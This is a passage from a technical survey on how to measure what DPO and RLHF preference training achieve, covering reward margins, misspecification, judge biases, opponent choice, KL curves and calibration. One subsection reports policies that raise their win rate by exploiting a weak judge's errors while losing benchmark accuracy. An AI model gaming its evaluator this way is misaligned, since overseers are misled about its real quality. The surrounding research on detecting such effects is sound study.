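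A test with deliberately bad reference models produced larger differences. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, used the result as the reference model, and ran preference training on the remaining pairs. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference model | Pairs the RLHF optimum would misrank | DPO, win rate | Constrained method, win rate |
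|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The constrained method also corrected the order of more of the misranked training pairs. This is good evidence that it works better than DPO when the reference model is bad.

The reason for its success is less clear. Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to negative targets, which arise when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. They tested a simple fix, setting those targets to zero as HyPO does, but it reached only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the constrained method. Both methods remove the negative targets, so the ten-point difference must come from some other effect of the larger margin.

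Yang and colleagues also derive a version that requires each gap to exceed a fixed minimum. Without its smoothing, this version replaces the reference gap with the minimum wherever the reference gap is smaller. If the minimum is also zero, the result is the simple fix that did poorly. They give the smoothed version the stronger theoretical guarantees but did not test it.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

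The derivation of DPO also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses the consequences. An estimator is misspecified when the set of models it searches doesn't contain the true one.

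Of the implicit rewards the model can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted preference rates are closest to the true rates. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can express the true reward, it can match every rate and the weights don't matter. Otherwise it can't match them all, and the reward DPO picks depends on which pairs the developers collected.

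Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter t, which makes the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses proportional to eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ and 1. It starts at t = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising t makes the best response more likely relative to the worst, but it also makes the middle one less likely relative to the worst. The table gives the exact solutions for β = 1 when the data contain comparisons of only one pair, with unlimited votes in the true proportions.

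| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward | Average reward minus β · KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO on middle and worst | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO on best and middle | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO on best and worst | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66.4% | 9.1% | 24.5% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

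Training with DPO on the middle and worst responses makes the policy worse. Yet ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy on the dataset are both 100%, and the reward margin matches the raters' preferences exactly. So high accuracy does not show that training met the RLHF objective either.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps these numbers to combinations that would not change the RLHF solution near the reference model. In the example, the numbers can be 1.5 for the best and middle responses and 0 for the worst. The policy then only needs an implicit reward of +0.5 for the best response and −0.5 for the middle one, which its single parameter can produce.

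A comparison of DPO and AuxDPO used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. Ranking accuracy was measured on *RewardBench 2* as how often the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. DPO changed this accuracy by +14%, +14% and −8% relative to the starting models, and AuxDPO changed it by +32%, +43% and +18%. Generated answers also improved. On the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The comparison did not include an RLHF run, so it does not show whether AuxDPO came close to the RLHF solution.

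It is also unclear how much misspecification lowers the ranking accuracy of large models. A model with billions of parameters has far more of them than a preference dataset has pairs, so it may be able to fit every pair. Misspecification would then matter mainly for responses outside the data. The analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, while developers often use values of 0.1 or less.

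### The representation gap between RLHF and DPO

RLHF can also suffer from a limited model class, because its reward model may be unable to express the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the original RLHF objective, the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

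| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Policy cannot express the optimum | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either can be better |

If only the policy is limited, RLHF still finds the best policy the model can express, because it learns the true reward first and then optimises the objective directly. DPO may produce a worse policy, as in the three-response example. If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use one. If both are limited and can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO reach equally good policies, but online DPO can do better because its data are sampled from the current policy.

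The policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limited one, because its target is harder to learn. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while the policy has to set each token's probability according to the rewards that could follow it, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write each continuation. Even a simple reward, such as a point for a correct final answer, can therefore require complicated token probabilities.

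Shi, Song and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large on safety prompts, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they gave RLHF a weak reward model, in which only the last block and the output layer were trained, online DPO did better, whether or not half of the policy's layers were frozen.

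Limited data can create a gap between a reward model and a DPO model even when both could express the right answer. The researchers constructed a task with two-token responses where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, a reward model's estimation error can shrink in proportion to k · log d / n, while DPO's is at least proportional to d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constants.

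This advantage requires a reward model that searches for the few relevant features, which takes a lot of computation. The guarantee for a method that needs less computation is no better than d / n at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. In the accompanying experiment, ordinary reward models still ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards when trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, especially on the smaller sets.

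### Which aim each measurement can test

A low ranking accuracy shows directly that a policy does not make every chosen response the likelier one. Other aims need other measurements.

| Aim of training | Measurement that can test it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Make chosen responses likelier than rejected ones | Ranking accuracy | The policy's likelihoods |
| Make chosen responses gain on rejected ones | Implicit reward accuracy | The reference model's likelihoods as well |
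| Reach the RLHF optimum on given pairs | Reward margin, compared with the log-odds of the raters' choices | Many votes per pair and the value of β |
| Raise reward while staying close to the reference model | Average reward of generated responses minus β · KL | A reward that reflects real preferences |
| Write text that people prefer | Win rate | A suitable judge, comparison model and set of prompts |

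A policy can match the idealised ranking accuracy without having reached the RLHF optimum. If the optimum ranks 54.5% of pairs correctly, another policy could have the same accuracy and still order 91% of the pairs differently, by correcting all of the optimum's mistakes and making as many new ones. Checking the reward margins would distinguish the two policies, because the optimum has a specific margin for each pair, such as 1.1 for a pair on which 75% of raters agree.

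## Other ways to check what preference training achieved

Reward margins can show whether a policy has reached the RLHF optimum on the pairs in a dataset, but not whether people prefer the text the policy now writes, which is usually what the developer wants to know. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate is the only kind of test for this that preference data alone can support.

### Why two conditions lead to win rate

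Their argument starts from two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each always give the same response. The model's score must then rise with the probability that the judge prefers its response. Without this condition, a model that writes only dispreferred text could get a high score.

Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's score to be the weighted average of its parts' scores. If a program answers with one model 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the first model's score plus 0.7 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

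Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

the average of h( P(the judge prefers y to y₀ | x) )

The average is over prompts x, responses y from the model and responses y₀ from the opponent, and h is any strictly increasing function. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. In the proof, preference-consistency fixes the score for each combination of a prompt and two responses. Every model is a mixture of such fixed responses, so prevalence-consistency requires averaging these scores.

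Ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency. Suppose the judge prefers response A to the opponent's answer 70% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, and the dataset has a single pair, with A chosen and B rejected.

| Model | A | B | C | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% | 59% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0% | 31% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 35% | 25% | 40% | 100% | 45% |

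The mixture's win rate is halfway between those of the two models. If its ranking accuracy were also halfway between theirs, it would be 50%, but it is 100%. The mixture writes the bad response C 40% of the time, and ranking accuracy does not reflect this.

The result still leaves h to be chosen, and the ranking of two models can depend on that choice. Suppose model X has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while model Y has a 95% chance on half of the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. X has the higher win rate, 60% to 57.5%. If h is the log-odds, Y has the higher average, 0.78 to 0.41. Average reward equals this average log-odds plus a constant if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry all choices of h have the same best policy, but this doesn't determine which of two imperfect policies is better.

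The proof also covers only conclusions drawn from preferences. Tests of factual accuracy or safety use other information, so a developer can add them without contradicting the proof.

### What distorts a win rate

#### The judge

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared the judgments of twelve language models with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. On average, the models chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between the models and people was 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and about zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. Preference training often makes answers longer, so part of a rise in win rate may come from the models' stronger preference for length.

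The order of the responses also affects the verdict. When the researchers swapped the two responses, the judges gave the same verdict in only 65% of comparisons, though the most consistent judge did so in 87%. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this problem but doubles the number of judgements. Most of the judges also favoured responses from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and model.

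Adding more judges helped little, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. The five best agreed with each other more than with people, and their majority vote was no better than the best single judge. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. In more than half of these cases, the human annotator had seen a tie. (Each comparison had only one annotator, with a second person reviewing the label, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.)

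Reading a judge's explanation is a poor safeguard against wrong verdicts. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the explanation for a wrong verdict inferred that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time, so the explanations mostly supported whatever the judge had chosen. All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier, so these biases may be larger or smaller in current models.

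#### The opponent

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried each of 22 models as the opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, and measured how well each resulting ranking matched the one from comparing all models with each other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B as the opponent and 0.82 with o3, the strongest model in the set. Very strong and very weak opponents produced the worst matches, and the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

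Comparisons against a very strong opponent are often uninformative. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts don't show which of the others is better. The verdicts against o3 differed between two models on only 45% of prompts, averaged over all pairs. With o3 Mini, the best opponent by this measure, they differed on 61%.

These shares determine how many prompts a comparison needs. If one model is better on 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference reliably. A comparison against o3 Mini would therefore need about 1,000 prompts in total, and one against o3 almost 1,400. Many published differences between training methods are too small to establish with confidence on benchmarks of 750 or 805 prompts.

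A model that beats a shared opponent more often than another model does may also still lose to that other model in a direct comparison. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that a judge may prefer model A to B and B to C but not A to C, and recommends tournaments instead of a single opponent. A developer who wants to know whether a new preference-training method improves on an old one can often do something simpler and compare the two directly, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside opponent.

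#### Lost abilities

A policy can win more comparisons while getting worse at tasks that the comparisons don't cover. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran online DPO on small models and measured each policy's win rate against the starting model and its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With a weak DeBERTa-based reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10%.

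Accuracy collapsed in only some runs. For Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data with randomly selected pairs, it fell by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. A developer who trains only once could therefore miss the problem or overestimate it. The judge that labelled the training pairs also appears to have measured the win rate, so a policy could raise its win rate by exploiting that judge's errors. With a stronger reward model as the judge, Qwen3 1.7B had a lower win rate of 50% to 60%.

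A second judge would expose some of this exploitation, but it may share the first judge's errors. Running ordinary benchmarks before and after training requires few resources and no judge, and would also reveal drops in performance such as SimPO's on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

### Quality plotted against KL divergence

Plotting win rate against KL divergence from the reference model for several checkpoints shows whether an earlier checkpoint was better than the final one, and how far the model had to move to reach each win rate. The final win rate alone shows neither. Estimating the KL divergence requires only samples from the policy, not labels, so most of the work is judging responses at every checkpoint.

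Best-of-N sampling from the reference model is a benchmark for the curve. If the judge always prefers the better response and there are no ties, the best of N responses beats another random response from that model with probability N/(N + 1), and its distribution has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N from the reference model.

| N | KL divergence | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
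| 2 | 0.19 nats | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier work showing that the curves for best-of-N sampling and the RLHF optimum are close. A policy that has moved 10 nats to reach a win rate of only 70% has therefore made many changes that did not improve its text, at least by the standard of a perfectly consistent judge.

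Real judges are less consistent, and the responses of some models hardly differ in quality. Zhang and Ranganath have a formula for what to expect in that case. If a model learns perfectly from the preferred responses in pairs of its own samples, its win rate against its former self is

½ + 2 · the variance, across responses, of the average probability that the judge prefers a response

With a perfectly consistent judge, the variance is 1/12 and the formula gives a win rate of 67%, the same as best-of-2. If the standard deviation of these probabilities is only 0.1, the formula gives 52%. A low win rate may therefore mean that the training pairs offered little to learn from.

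The plot can also show when a loss is misleading. Zhang and Ranganath construct an example in which the judge prefers a good response to a middling one 90% of the time and the middling one to a bad one 60% of the time. The example applies DPO with β = 1 to pairs that each contain one response from the policy and one from the starting model.

| | Good | Middling | Bad | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
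|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Policy 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.86 |

Policy 1 has the lower loss, but policy 2 wins more often and has moved slightly less. Policy 2 has the higher loss because it greatly exaggerates how much better the middling response is than the bad one. On that pair, its loss is higher even than that of policy 1, which ranks the two responses in the wrong order. These differences are small, but the pairs come from the current policy, so fresh data alone do not make the loss a safe way to choose a checkpoint. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing by win rate.

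KL divergence has limitations as a measure of distance. It is summed over tokens, so a policy that differs from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats away with 200-token answers and 20 nats away with 400-token answers. It is also averaged over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. The other axis is a win rate, so the judge's errors also affect the curve.

### The likelihood of chosen responses

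Detecting likelihood displacement takes little extra compute, because DPO training already computes the necessary log-probabilities. Plotting how much the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have each changed since the start of training, alongside the margin, shows whether those of the chosen responses are rising or only falling less than those of the rejected ones.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is a reason to look further, but it does not prove harm, as the refusal experiment with filtered pairs showed. The developer has to find out which responses became more likely instead. One way is Ren and Sutherland's method of scoring paraphrases of the chosen response. If the model has only shifted to another good wording, some of the paraphrases should have become more likely. Scoring them takes one more pass through the model, but it tests only responses that someone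 thought to write, and reading a few dozen new samples can reveal others.

### Ranking accuracy on the policy's own samples

One can keep the test pairs up to date by sampling two responses per prompt from the current policy, having a judge choose the better one, and checking whether the chosen response has the higher likelihood or implicit reward.

A result near chance, like the one Tang and colleagues found, is hard to interpret because the measure depends on how much the responses vary in quality. Suppose every response is either good or bad, the implicit reward always ranks a good one above a bad one, and the judge labels pairs of equal quality at random. If half of the policy's responses are good, half of the pairs contain one good and one bad response, and accuracy is 75%. If 90% are good, only 18% of the pairs are mixed, and accuracy is 59%. Accuracy drops by 16 points even though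 the policy has improved and its ranking is still perfect. Letting the judge declare ties and excluding those pairs would avoid this problem.

The test also needs new labels for every checkpoint, so it costs about as much as measuring a win rate. It is most useful before a training round in which the policy labels its own responses.

### Agreement between what a model writes and what it endorses

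Researchers can also ask a model whether an answer is correct. They compare its judgements with the probability that it would write the answer, and call the difference the generator-validator gap. This comparison doesn't require human preferences or a second model.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between how a model generates answers and how it judges them by correlating two scores across many candidate answers. For the candidate "mammal", the first score is the log-odds of the answer's first token after a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of". The second is the log-odds of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether a poodle is a mammal. Gemma 2 2B gave "fruit" as its most likely completion for olives, but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Its correlation was 0.76 on categories like these and 0.58 on synonyms. It was 0.19 on the trivia questions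 in TriviaQA, where the test used only correct answers.

The training method, also named RankAlign, takes pairs of answers and trains the model to endorse the one it is more likely to write. This raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. But on TriviaQA, correct answers ranked much lower among Gemma's likely completions, and their mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.53 to 0.10. The model had become more consistent but much worse at answering, so agreement is not evidence of quality without a separate test of accuracy.

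#### Correcting for how common a string is

The comparison also ignores how common each wording is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right, so a model should endorse both, but it should write "heart attack" more often because that term is more common. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction from a simple model of how a rational speaker answers.

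The speaker is unsure which answers are valid. Let V be the probability it gives to y being valid. Asked for a correct answer, it picks only from those it considers valid, and asked for an incorrect one, only from those it considers invalid. Hence

P(writes y when asked for a correct answer) = V · (how often it picks y when y is valid)

P(writes y when asked for an incorrect answer) = (1 − V) · (how often it picks y when y is invalid)

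If the speaker picks y equally often in both situations, dividing one equation by the other cancels that factor, and the log-odds of V equal the difference between the two log-probabilities. In this made-up example, the answer should be a noble gas.

| Answer | Probability of being valid | How often picked when eligible | Written as a correct answer | Written as an incorrect answer | Corrected score |
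|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 99% | 40% | 39.6% | 0.4% | 4.6 |
| Oganesson | 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 4.6 |
| Oxygen | 5% | 40% | 2% | 38% | −2.9 |

Plain likelihood ranks the wrong answer, oxygen, above the correct answer, oganesson. The corrected score gives helium and oganesson equal scores and oxygen a much lower one. DPO's implicit reward has a similar form, since it also subtracts a log-probability that reflects how likely the text was anyway. DPO takes this baseline from an earlier model, while the corrected score takes it from the same model with a different prompt.

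The uncorrected score of a response is its summed log-probability. To correct it, the researchers subtract either the response's log-probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer or its log-probability with no prompt. They then measure ranking accuracy, which is how often a correct response scores higher than an incorrect response to the same prompt.

| Task and model | No correction | Prompt for an incorrect answer | No prompt |
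|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval), Gemma 2 9B | 57.5% | 64.5% | 81.0% |
| Python code (HumanEval), Gemma 4 31B | 65.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Naming members of a category, Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 81.2% | 77.7% |

On IFEval, the instruction-tuned Gemma model ranks fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by plain likelihood, like most of the models that Chen and colleagues scored. Subtracting each response's log-probability without the prompt raises its accuracy to 81%, with no training. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from how likely the responses were regardless of the prompt. Length contributed to this, because some of the incorrect responses were short and generic. However, the IFEval test has only 20 prompts, and the researchers capitalized variable names in the correct HumanEval solutions to make those solutions less likely.

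Ranking sometimes improved while agreement with the model's own judgements fell. On HumanEval, subtracting the unprompted log-probability lowered the correlation with those judgements from 0.34 to 0.22, while the other correction raised it to 0.39.

The paper also turns the correction into a training method, FLORA, which adjusts what the model writes to fit its own judgements, the reverse of RankAlign. On HumanEval, FLORA raised Gemma 4's ranking accuracy from 72.9% to 94.2% and the correlation from 0.22 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same task reached 84.5% with Gemma but did better than FLORA with Qwen3.5 9B (94.1% to 88.9%). FLORA did not make the model's own judgements less accurate. All of these figures describe fixed sets of responses, and the paper does not show that the answers the model generates improved.

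### Calibration

People may prefer confident answers, right or wrong, so preference training could make a model's confidence less reliable. Two reviews of earlier work, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), conclude that post-training with RLHF harms calibration. One explanation in the second is that reward models tend to score confident responses higher regardless of correctness.

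Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested DPO directly in *Know When You're Wrong* and found a milder result. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on seven tasks with checkable answers and measured its confidence from the probability it gave to its answer, or to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A model that is 90% confident in everything and right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 50%.

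| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |

DPO reduced the calibration error, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the higher accuracy, but made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This separation fell most on GSM8K, from 77.3% to 62.9%. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so much of any damage may have happened earlier. The evidence justifies measuring calibration before and after preference training, but not assuming that DPO always makes it worse. The test takes little extra work if the developer already runs benchmarks, but it can't measure calibration on open-ended answers that nobody can mark as right or wrong.

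### Matching the measurement to the question

| Question | Measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer the new answers to the old ones? | Win rate against the starting model, in both orders, with a judge that played no part in training | Biases that the judge shares with the training labels |
| Which of several trained models writes best? | Direct comparisons, or a middling opponent if there are many models | Small differences need over 1,000 prompts |
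| Has training gone too far? | Win rate against KL divergence at several checkpoints | Longer answers raise the KL divergence |
| Are chosen responses gaining, or are rejected ones just falling faster? | Log-probabilities of both, relative to the reference model | No information on which other responses gained |
| Has the model learned which of two given responses is better? | Implicit reward accuracy on held-out pairs | Says little about the text the model writes |
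| Can the model label its own responses for another round? | Implicit reward accuracy on fresh samples, without ties | New labels for every checkpoint |
| Does the model write what it would endorse? | Correlation of the two scores, corrected for how common a string is | Both can be wrong together |
| Has it lost other abilities? | Benchmarks before and after, over several runs | Only covers the abilities tested |
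| Can users rely on its confidence? | Calibration error and AUROC | Needs answers that are clearly right or wrong |
| Will a reward model train this policy well? | Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy, then a short training run | Short runs can miss later over-optimisation |
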